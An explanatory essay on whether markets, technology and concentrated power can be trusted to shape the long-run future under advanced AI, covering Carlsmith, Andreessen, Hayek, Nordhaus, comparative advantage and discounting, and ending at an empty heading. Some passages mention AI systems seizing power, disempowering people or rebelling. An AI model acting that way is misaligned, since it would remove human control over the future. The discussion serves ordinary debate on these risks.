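# Can power and techno-capital be trusted to steer the long-run future under advanced AI?

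## What does it mean to trust power and techno-capital with the future?

In August 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about artificial intelligence and who or what should shape the long-run future. Metacast's *Joe Carlsmith* (2024) reproduces the episode's description, which lists "whether we can trust power/techno-capital" as the first topic. Techno-capital means markets, investment and technological change taken as one self-reinforcing process that no one directs. The question is whether people can safely leave the future to that process, or to whoever holds the most power, once machines can do most of what people do.

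Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a world in which AI systems are vastly more powerful than people, and people keep their standing only if the systems choose to let them. Patel thought this put too much weight on motives. He expects the US government to protect him because of its incentives, institutions and norms, and does not count on its "motives" at all. The objection is fair, since most people who keep money in a bank know nothing about the bankers' character.

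Carlsmith answered by sorting scenarios according to how much power people hand to AI and how much AI takes for itself. The scariest, to him, is one in which a single project reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so fast that the wider economy has hardly begun to use it. In milder cases, people have already given AI control of the military, scientific research or cybersecurity. At the far end, they have deliberately handed over most of their civilisation, perhaps under competitive pressure, and AI runs the police and the courts. He considers this case "somewhat safer", partly because societies often adopt technology slowly, but he also thinks that by then people may no longer understand what is going on around them. Laws and norms would still exist, but he would want to know much more about what they would do in such a world before anyone relied on them.

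Patel and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. The incentives Patel relies on work through people, such as a judge who reads the file or an officer who refuses an order. Without those people, the rules may still bind, but nobody is in a good position to know. Later in the conversation, Carlsmith added that free speech, democracy and property rights depend on the character of citizens and would not survive if citizens were vicious enough, so institutions seem to work partly because of people's motives. Carlsmith claims only that we don't yet know whether automated institutions would fail, and that we should find out before the handover.

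### Power, steering and advanced AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith (2024) examines the opposite impulse, the wish to take control of the future ("yang" is his word for active, controlling effort). He also discusses the machine's most committed supporters, such as the writer Nick Land, who in his reading are much less selective than optimists like Andreessen about where the machine leads.

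Power is the ability to get one's way whether or not others agree, through force, law, wealth or control of technology. States and companies have it now, and AI systems might gain it. To steer the future is to have a lasting influence on which values it serves. A ruler can do this on purpose, but a process can also do it if its effects determine which values survive, even though nobody intended the result.

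Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically and militarily useful work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, others not for decades. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith argued that human labour will be uncompetitive almost everywhere once technology is as advanced as it can get. He does not think a preference for human priests or poets will make much difference.

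Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to protect a sleeping child, the guard does the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the child is what the parent cares about. A machine could replace the guard without changing the other two. So even if human labour loses its market value, that doesn't settle whose values will direct the machines. Carlsmith admits that this picture is alien and rests on assumptions one could question in many ways, such as the idea that a person's values can be separated so neatly from the person. It is still useful because it distinguishes the question of jobs from the question of who steers the future.

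### Trusting a process and trusting a holder of power

Trusting something with the future means leaving the outcome to it and expecting a good one. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith said of letting go in general that someone who cares how things turn out but does not act is hoping that whatever else determines the outcome will produce a good one. The term "power/techno-capital" covers two quite different things that one might trust in this way. One is competition, which is a process that nobody controls, and the other is a holder of power, such as a government or a company, which makes decisions.

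Power and techno-capital go wrong in different ways. In an arms race, which is one of Carlsmith's examples, two countries fear a war and each builds weapons to match the other's. Both end up with large arsenals that nobody chose, when both would have preferred small ones and the money for something else. A kinder leader on one side would change little, since a country that disarms alone is weaker. An agreement that each side could rely on the other to keep would help, as Carlsmith says, though he concedes that this is easier said than done.

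Soviet collectivisation was a failure of the other sort, because it resulted from somebody's choice. Around 1930 Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms and set out to destroy the kulaks, the better-off peasants, as a class. Patel himself raised the case, saying that the policy killed millions, caused a huge famine, nearly brought down the regime and met no practical need. A deal between rivals would not have helped, because the peasants had nothing to bargain with. The country lacked a check, meaning a person, body, rule or technical limit that can stop or reverse a decision by someone who holds power.

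Patel chose the Bolsheviks as his example because, as he told it, they believed they were guarding something good that raw competition would destroy. He suspected that critics of AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) see the same belief behind it. Carlsmith answered by separating two aims. The first, stopping AI from killing or violently disempowering people, is close to self-defence, which almost every moral tradition permits. The second, deciding where the future eventually goes, is much more ambitious and needs a much better justification.

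This is hard because fixing one failure tends to create the conditions for the other. Holding rivals to an arms agreement may require a party strong enough to punish cheats, and the rivals then have to trust that party. Surrounding it with equals brings the rivalry back. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay *Meditations on Moloch* Carlsmith quotes at length, described this as a choice between risking Stalin and being "stuck in every stupid multipolar trap". By a multipolar trap, he means a situation where many competitors push one another into a result that none of them wants.

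Real institutions are often mixtures. The US government in Patel's example holds enormous power, but he trusts it because of a process around it. His trust would be misplaced if the officials were bad and the process was too weak to restrain them, or if the process rewarded the wrong things.

Trusting power or techno-capital need not be naive. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith points out that someone who goes strictly by evidence can still trust parents, institutions or natural processes if they have a good record. Constant vigilance also has downsides, and it is worthwhile only where the person checking would do better than whatever they are checking. But the record of today's states and markets comes from a world in which they needed human workers and soldiers.

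### Three arrangements

In open competition, rivals contend with few limits and no one chooses the overall outcome. Patel suggested that competition between AI companies might preserve a balance of power, though people who worry about AI usually see racing as a threat to a good future. He wondered whether this was one of the stronger arguments against nationalising AI. Wide use of AI could also help defenders, for example by testing every website for weaknesses before an attacker does. If only one group had the technology, it could stage a sort of revolution.

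Under a single authority, one state, company or coalition can overrule all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton. Carlsmith describes it as a world order coordinated enough to escape multipolar traps, such as losing to whoever is most willing to give up goodness for power. A singleton does not have to be a tyranny, since a coalition that made its decisions by fair votes and could enforce them everywhere would qualify. Alexander ends up wanting something like it, "a Gardener over the entire universe". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the view that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what is truly valuable, come to want it and mostly achieve it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. The argument depends most on the second of these steps, because a dictator could understand what is valuable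 and still prefer something else.

Divided power means that many hold power under common rules and can restrain one another. Carlsmith favours this arrangement. He told Patel that finding the right dictator is the wrong project, and that people should aim for growth that includes a great many parties and has no single point of failure. His Stanford lecture illustrates the common rules with a neighbour who spends his weekends in the backyard on a hobby that Carlsmith would call very low value. You could rearrange the yard to better effect, but you aren't allowed to because it belongs to him. He isn't allowed to torture anyone there either. Liberal societies handle most differences in values this way, by dividing things up, setting a few limits and otherwise leaving people alone.

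Open competition among many powerful parties doesn't necessarily give ordinary people any say. Carlsmith pressed Patel on this, arguing that people who say good AIs will defeat the bad ones assume that somebody has managed to build good ones. If every company builds a superintelligence it cannot control, those systems will check one another, but none of them need be working for human beings. Patel doubted that training would fail at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all at once. Carlsmith thought it quite possible, because the companies use similar methods and share the same gaps in understanding, or because someone might steal one company's model and run it elsewhere. Neither of them could settle how likely that is, but the distinction between having many powerful parties and giving ordinary people a say holds either way.

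Divided power also involves control, because common rules have to stop somebody from doing something. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limiting competition a good deal, "despite many risks that this entails". The boundaries between the arrangements are blurry, since rules strong enough to bind everyone begin to resemble a single authority, and rules that nobody enforces leave open competition in place.

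### Why the long run, and what counts as good

Governments and markets make mistakes constantly and mostly recover. When asked what future he would be happy with, Carlsmith described to Patel a process of small changes, in which people alter something, many of them notice whether it was good, they react, and then they take another step. He added that he doesn't think this is the same as raw competition. This is an attractive description of how societies have learned, but the process works only as long as people can undo their errors.

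Lock-in is a state of affairs that those in control can preserve for a very long time and that others cannot undo. Advanced AI might make it possible, for instance by letting a small group keep power without needing anyone else's cooperation, but this is uncertain. In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that permanent control of competition would require foresight, a way to manage conflicts inside the ruling system, a way to respond to outside shocks, and some protection against gradual changes in values. He left open whether such control is possible. Competition can also have permanent results, even with nobody in charge, because a way of life that loses completely may leave no one to revive it.

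The future is long enough that even a modest chance of lock-in matters. Patel wondered whether the stakes in these debates come from space, where most future people might live. Carlsmith agreed that the stakes are much smaller if we count only the solar system. He also said that most people are thinking about their own world and their children, and that the Earth alone has perhaps 500 million to a billion years left.

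Asking whether power or competition will lead somewhere good requires little theory of goodness. Carlsmith gives some examples of what people fear losing (consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering), but he asks his audience to grant only that might and right are different concepts, though they may turn out to go together in practice. The question makes sense as long as it makes sense to say that the strongest side won and that this was bad. Only someone who approves of strength wherever it leads has no reason to ask it, and that person has to approve of whatever the strong do to everyone else.

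Carlsmith also expects even good futures to be strange, and he offered Patel a comparison with mathematics. In it, a visitor to a distant civilisation finds that it has an answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The answer is either right or wrong, and it matters which, even though the visitor can't tell.

How hopeful people should be about leaving things alone depends partly on how much they ask of the future. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand. A random shake will almost never produce a sandcastle, but it will nearly always satisfy someone who would accept anything except a sandcastle. People who mainly want a future without suffering have more reason for hope, since most arrangements of matter don't suffer, though the amount of suffering that already exists weakens that hope.

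## Why do some people trust markets and technology?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen makes the case for trusting techno-capital. He argues that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to run a technological economy. He also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if people agree with him.

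Most of the text consists of sentences beginning "We believe". *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), a hostile review in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, compares it to a religious catechism. The comparison is fair to the style, but several of the beliefs come from serious economics, and anyone can check most of them against evidence.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

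Andreessen takes his main argument against central planning from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is spread across many people. He accepted that if one mind knew everybody's preferences and every available resource and technique, it could work out the best use of them by logic alone. But nobody has all this knowledge. A shipping agent knows about a vessel that is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. By the time such facts reached a ministry they would be out of date, and many would never be recorded in statistics.

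Prices get around the problem. Suppose somebody discovers a new use for tin, or a large tin mine closes. Either way the price rises, so tin users cut back, some of them switch to other metals, and suppliers of those metals produce more. Hardly any of them need to know what happened, only that tin has become scarcer and by how much compared with other things.

Hayek's argument is stronger than the common complaint that planned economies give people no reason to work hard. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* notes that Hayek's mentor, Ludwig von Mises, had stressed the lack of incentives, whereas Hayek thought planners would fail even if incentives were no problem. The economist Oskar Lange had already proposed that planners could set prices and adjust them in response to shortages and gluts. Much later, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued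 that modern computers remove much of the difficulty. Advanced AI would help planners further, since it could read far more reports than any ministry. But it would also make the economy more complicated to plan, and some knowledge appears only when somebody risks money on a new product, so Hayek's argument probably survives in a weaker form.

Hayek's argument is about means, however. A higher price for tin reflects what buyers will pay, but it doesn't reflect the harm from a mine that is poisoning a river unless somebody has to pay for the damage. Economists' theorem about the efficiency of markets excludes such cases. Hayek gives a good reason to distrust a single authority that wants to run the economy, but a much weaker reason to trust the direction the economy is taking.

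### Who keeps the gains from invention

According to Andreessen, the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society, so innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". The figure comes from a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price and keep the savings, or rivals can force the price down. To measure how much innovators keep, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from NBER, the economics research network that issued his paper, reports that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first and about 2.2% in total. The total share is lower because competitors catch up, and Nordhaus estimated that the extra profit shrinks by about 20%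 a year. At those rates, if an invention saves $100 a year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while the savings continue.

Nordhaus was mainly interested in the stock market. Between 1995 and 2000 the value of internet and computer companies rose by about $6 trillion. He showed that this might make sense if entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations, but they had never kept anywhere near that much. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators receive only a tiny fraction of the social return.

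The estimate is a good reason to think that ordinary people gain from innovation, but it is an average over all productivity growth, including growth from public research and from ideas that nobody owned, so a successful inventor may keep far more than 2%. It also leaves out harm to third parties. The period it covers ends in 2001, and since the 1970s American industries have become more concentrated and their markups have risen. Firms gave up the other 98% because of competition, so a company whose AI systems kept it permanently ahead of imitators might keep a much larger share.

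### The record on poverty and life expectancy

The historical record is the strongest evidence for trusting markets and technology. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that the number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, even though the world's population grew by nearly three billion. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today.

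In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis replies to a Gizmodo writer who called the manifesto a defense of "unrestrained capitalism". He argues that its account of growth is standard and belongs to no political camp. Adding more workers or machines brings diminishing returns, so in the long run incomes rise only if technology improves. He quotes Paul Krugman, a left-leaning economist, saying much the same about productivity. Pethokoukis is right about this, but he also gives government a big role that the manifesto barely covers, especially in paying for basic research that businesses tend not to do.

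China's income poverty fell enormously after the market reforms that began in 1978, which is consistent with Andreessen's argument. But its life expectancy rose from about 40 or less in 1949 to about 65 by 1980, mostly under a planned economy and despite a famine that the government caused. Vaccination, basic medical care and schooling accounted for much of this gain. Elsewhere, too, states and international bodies ran the campaigns that ended smallpox and immunised most of the world's children.

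Andreessen's own examples also involve more than markets. He credits technology with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice that averted hunger in Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations and several governments paid for much of the breeding. Farmers then bought seed and fertiliser and sold grain in markets, often with state support. The record is a strong argument against abolishing markets and a fairly strong one for technology, but it is weak evidence about markets without government intervention, because few of the countries that did well left their markets alone.

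### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Andreessen also claims that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The English economist David Ricardo gave the principle its classic form in the early 19th century. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

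Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or pack 20 parcels in an hour, while a person can process one invoice or pack two parcels. The machine is better at both. But each parcel the machine packs means five fewer invoices processed, while each parcel the person packs means only half an invoice fewer, so the person should pack parcels. Suppose also that anyone can run such a machine for $50 an hour. It then costs $2.50 to have a machine pack a parcel, and no employer will pay a person more than that for the same job. The person can earn up to $5 an hour from parcels, compared with 50 cents from invoices. That is $40 for an eight-hour day, enough to live on if food and a room cost $20 a day.

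Suppose the cost of running the machine falls to $5 an hour. The person still earns ten times as much from packing parcels as from invoices, so comparative advantage still holds and the person should still pack parcels. But the most anyone will now pay the person is 50 cents an hour, or $4 a day. Cheap machines make many goods cheaper, but food and housing also require land and energy, which the owners of machines want too. If food and a room still cost more than $4 a day, the person cannot live on the wage.

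No law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Even without AI, wages can be too low to cover basic needs. A comment under *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* cites figures showing that about a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, cannot afford a healthy diet.

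The blogger and economist Noah Smith has defended a more careful version of Andreessen's claim. If chips and electricity are scarce, a machine's time stays expensive, and it would be wasteful to spend it on parcels rather than more valuable work. People would then keep the parcel work and might earn well. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* counters that such economic models rely on simplifications that may fail once AI is everywhere. The disagreement is about whether companies can add machines faster than they find valuable new work for them, and Ricardo's principle does not settle it.

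The history of automation partly supports Andreessen. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that two centuries of automation have raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment. Past machines usually did particular tasks while people did the rest, but he argues that a technology able to do every task might break this pattern.

### Do markets make people better or worse?

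Carlsmith told Patel that free institutions would not survive if citizens were vicious enough. Andreessen worries less about character because he thinks markets work even if people are not well intentioned. He also believes markets "exploit the best of us to benefit all of us". If trading made people less moral, markets might slowly destroy the morality they depend on.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small societies of hunters, herders and farmers, and reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum. People in societies with more market trade tended to offer more. So did people whose work required cooperation outside the family, such as the whale hunters of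 Lamalera in Indonesia, who made the highest offers.

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the team measured market exposure more precisely, as the share of calories a household buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. Greater exposure was again associated with fairer offers to strangers, and so was membership of a world religion. These are correlations, so perhaps people who already treat strangers fairly find it easier to build markets. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that markets make everyone selfish.

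Armin Falk and Nora Szech came closer to testing cause and effect. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), they had some participants in Germany choose between receiving 10 euros and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were real, and the laboratory would have killed them as surplus without the experiment. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs over 20 euros, and the seller's mouse died if they made a deal. About 72% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, as were about 76% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

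The comparison was flawed because the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had several rounds. People may become less careful about a moral choice the more often they face it. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir ran new experiments in which people outside a market also decided repeatedly. They found that repetition rather than trading explained the decline. In the same year, Christoph Huber and colleagues pooled 45 experimental designs with more than 18,000 participants and found that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average.

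This evidence gives Andreessen some support. People with more experience of markets tend to treat strangers more fairly, and taking part in a market does not seem to corrupt people quickly. But the experiments involved individuals making small decisions over about an hour, so they cannot show how a company behaves when it may lose its whole business to a rival.

### Does the machine work for us?

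Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed the idea in the 1990s. Andreessen says the machine "serves us", but Land disagrees. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. His best-known sentence on the subject, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", comes from *Meltdown* (1994).

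Land's writing is closer to horror fiction than to economics, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claims. But his basic idea is simply that techno-capital rewards whatever helps it grow. People have benefited because they have helped it grow as workers, inventors and customers, but nothing in the process requires that to continue.

Andreessen does not answer this. He argues that the machine serves people because falling prices benefit everyone who buys things and because the best ideas win. Both reasons are good as long as firms grow mainly by pleasing human customers, but they would be weaker if AI systems did most of the buying as well as the work. The manifesto also assumes without argument that the values that win such a competition would be good.

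The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Land and two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. In 2022 these accounts launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computing company, is behind @BasedBeffJezos. The movement's founding notes say that it has no particular allegiance to biological life, so it is closer to Land than to the manifesto on whom progress is for. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, describes the manifesto as effective-accelerationist, which is right about the policy but misses this difference.

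### Growth as a guide to the long run

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more careful case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He starts from the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people today. Small differences in growth rates then matter a great deal because they compound. After a century, an economy that grows at 2% a year is 7.2 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times at 1%. Cowen argues that we are very bad at predicting the remote effects of most policies, but that we can be fairly confident a much richer society will offer people longer lives, more choices and more ways of solving their problems. So he recommends aiming for the highest rate of growth that can last.

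Cowen attaches conditions that the manifesto mostly lacks. His measure of wealth includes leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment. He holds that growth may almost never override basic human rights. And because he cares about growth that lasts, a technology with a real chance of ending civilisation is a bad bet even if it makes everyone rich first. His argument supports trust in techno-capital only if someone can ensure that the process meets those conditions.

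Sympathetic critics focus on the danger. In *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Andreessen about almost all of human history, but thinks that technology has since become too powerful for simple optimism. Machine guns and rapid-firing artillery made the First World War a slaughter, and the Second was worse. The world avoided nuclear war during the Cold War partly because individuals such as the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov stayed calm. Ngo says that a techno-optimist has to explain how to avoid catastrophe from the weapons that techno-optimists build, and that nobody has yet done so.

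In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks that existing institutions will probably one day discover a "recipe for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He gives the example of researchers who accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, far deadlier. Superhuman AI would probably lead to such discoveries sooner, and a system that obeyed the wrong person could be as dangerous as one that rebelled. Nielsen does not claim to have proved any of this. He says that people's views depend a lot on their training, and that physicists and chemists, who have a sense of how much in nature is still undiscovered, tend to find the danger more plausible than economists do.

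Andreessen puts "existential risk", "risk management" and the precautionary principle on his list of enemies. Nuclear power is a reasonable example for him, since countries that were afraid of reactors often burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people. But this is an example of how societies can misjudge risks, and better risk management would also have helped. Meyer similarly says that such concepts need not stop anyone from pursuing abundance, and could help define the route.

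### Can anyone change the course of technology?

The arguments so far have been that people should leave markets and technology alone. Others argue that people have no choice. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up, and the piece ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. Mechanize supplies training environments for AI systems, with the aim, stated in its *How to fully automate software engineering*, of speeding up progress towards a fully automated economy.

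Barnett and colleagues conclude that a society develops roughly what works, as soon as it can. Their evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army, although their ancestors had been separated from those of Europeans for more than 10,000 years.

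They also address the obvious counterexamples. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. The rule they propose is that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

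Drago replies point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He too has a stake in the debate, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which wants AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Governments and investors backed renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the Apollo programme reached the Moon long before markets would have paid for it. Drago also objects that the theory can never be wrong, since its supporters can say that any undeveloped technology must not have been decisive. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues give a test that people could apply in advance, and full automation would probably pass it.

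Nuclear weapons are a poor example for Mechanize's argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could build them, and South Africa made a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Treaties, alliances and threats had a large effect on which countries have the bomb, even though they did not eliminate it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

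That concession matters a great deal for the long-run future. Even if machines will one day do all the work, people could still influence when it happens, who owns the machines and which safeguards come first. Andreessen is not a determinist, since he believes regulation stopped nuclear power and could slow AI. And even if Mechanize were right that nobody can steer, that wouldn't be a reason to expect a good outcome. The company has to argue separately that full automation is desirable. It points to longer lives, less pain and great abundance, but doesn't explain how people who no longer earn wages would get their share.

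## Whose interests do markets serve?

Nearly everyone who has gained from markets had something to sell, usually their labor, and spent the money on things they wanted. Economists can state quite precisely what markets do for such people, but they can promise much less to anyone with nothing to sell.

The main result is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in the early 1950s. If markets are complete and competitive, their outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. To see why, suppose another arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Her part of it must cost more than she has at market prices, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's part must cost at least as much as they spend now, or they could have had something just as good with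 money left over. The whole arrangement therefore costs more than everybody's income combined. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply it.

Pareto efficiency only rules out waste. *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) describes a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. This is Pareto efficient if no slave could gain without someone else losing. Starvation can also be efficient if the only way to relieve it is to take something from people who would survive anyway.

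### What the theorem assumes

Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including goods that will arrive at a future date or only if a certain event occurs. For example, people would need to be able to buy protection today against a flood in 2150. There must also be no external harms, such as factory smoke that affects people who had no part in the deal. No buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices, and buyers must know what they are getting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), Lisa Herzog adds that preferences must be stable and points out that the strict conditions never hold in practice.

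A real market may do well even if it doesn't meet the conditions of the first welfare theorem, because those conditions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a blog post, complains that people often reverse the theorem and conclude that markets that don't meet its conditions are inefficient. But when the conditions aren't met, supporters of markets have to rely on evidence, such as the fall in poverty, because the theorem's proof doesn't apply.

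The theorem also assumes that people's choices measure what is good for them. Hammond notes that most governments reject this assumption in some cases, which is why they ban narcotic drugs and make children go to school. Herzog discusses the related worry that sellers may shift people's wants towards whatever is most profitable to supply. A market could then be very good at satisfying wants that people would prefer not to have.

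### How markets weigh people's wants

Suppose a data centre auctions a week of computing time. One bidder has $1,000,000 and wants to make films for his own amusement, which he values at $300,000. A thousand other people have $100 each and want to run a program that could find a treatment for a disease they all have. They pool their money and bid $100,000, and he wins by bidding slightly more. They need the time much more than he does, but the result is Pareto efficient, because giving them the time would make him worse off and they don't have enough money to compensate him.

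If they had owned the time from the start, they might well have refused to sell it for $300 each. That outcome would also have been efficient, so efficiency is no reason to prefer either one. According to the second welfare theorem, which needs stricter assumptions, markets can lead to almost any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. If the government took $500,000 from the rich bidder and gave the others $500 each, they would have $600,000 between them and could outbid him. But real governments mostly tax things like income, which can discourage people from working and investing, and the theorem doesn't account for this effect.

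The economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market produces the outcome a planner would choose by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but with more weight on the wellbeing of richer people. If the planner weighted everyone equally, they would want to move money to the poor, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* explains these "Negishi weights" as multiplying the effect on each person's wellbeing by that person's wealth. Take two people who live on $50,000 and $1,000 a year. On a common assumption, losing a tenth of their income would hurt them equally, but with Negishi weights the richer person's loss counts 50 times as much.

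Some economists build these weights into models of climate policy, including RICE, which Nordhaus helped create. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that without the weights, such models would recommend equalising incomes across the world, which the modellers thought unrealistic. One modeller, Alan Manne, described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". Stanton objects that most people who use the models' results have never heard of the weights.

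In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) ran RICE with equal weights on everyone's welfare. The optimal worldwide carbon price rose by about 15%, mainly because Africa, the poorest region, stands to lose most from climate change. That increase is perhaps surprisingly small for such a large change in how much each person's welfare counts. When Lang allowed carbon prices to be higher in rich countries than in poor ones, optimal total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

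### Those who cannot pay at all

Markets weight people's preferences by wealth, so poor people have some influence on what an economy produces, but people not yet born have no money and cannot sign contracts. Animals enter markets only as goods, and their suffering affects prices only if human buyers care about it or the law makes it expensive. The law treats AI systems as property, and any money they make belongs to someone else, so they would be in a similar position if they turned out to have interests, which is uncertain.

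The theorem counts only the preferences of consumers, so a market could satisfy all its assumptions and still be terrible for animals. Economists would not call this a market failure unless it bothered a human.

The philosopher John Broome imagined a trust fund that borrows against future people's earnings and bids on their behalf for things they would want today, such as a cleaner environment. He concluded that they would secure more for themselves this way than markets now leave them. Cowen (2001), in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, replies that this begs the question, because the fund has to convert their future wealth into money today, and the result depends on the interest rate. At 5% a year, a promise of $1 billion from people living 200 years from now would let the fund borrow only about $58,000.

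### What 5% a year does to a distant harm

Discounting uses a rate of return to convert future costs and benefits into today's money. Someone who can earn 5% a year will treat $105 next year as worth $100 now. Over 200 years, money growing at 5% multiplies about 17,300 times, so a $1 billion harm 200 years away counts as about $58,000 today. Anyone who decides by this figure will refuse to spend more than that now to prevent the harm. The 5% rate is within the 4–6% range for the return on private capital that Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel cite from Nordhaus.

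A sensible argument for discounting money is that the $58,000, invested at 5% and left alone for two centuries, would grow to $1 billion for the victims. But this works only if someone makes the investment and protects it throughout, and if money can make up for the harm.

Economists often break the discount rate into two parts with the formula r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, growth at 2% and η equal to 2, the rate is 5%. Four of those five points come from the assumption that future people will be richer. If growth stopped, the rate would fall to 1% and the same harm would count as about $137 million. A high rate is therefore least suitable for judging a disaster that would leave future people poor.

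The remaining 1% is hard to defend when the victims are other people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the moral importance of an event does not shrink by some percentage each year. He and Cowen imagined someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Cowen adds that people don't wait through the years before they are born, so impatience gives no reason to discount those years.

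Parents care about their children, and that affects how much they save. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) argues that this isn't enough. Suppose each generation cares half as much about its children's wellbeing as about its own consumption. Market prices, at best, reflect weights of 1 for the parents' consumption, 1/2 for the children's and 1/4 for the grandchildren's. Now suppose a planner also gives the children's own point of view half the weight of the parents'. This adds 1/2 to the children's weight and 1/4 to the grandchildren's, so the weights become 1, 1 and 1/2. Using market prices alone gives direct weight only to people now alive, which Millner and Heal call a "tyranny of the present".

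### Climate change and animal farming

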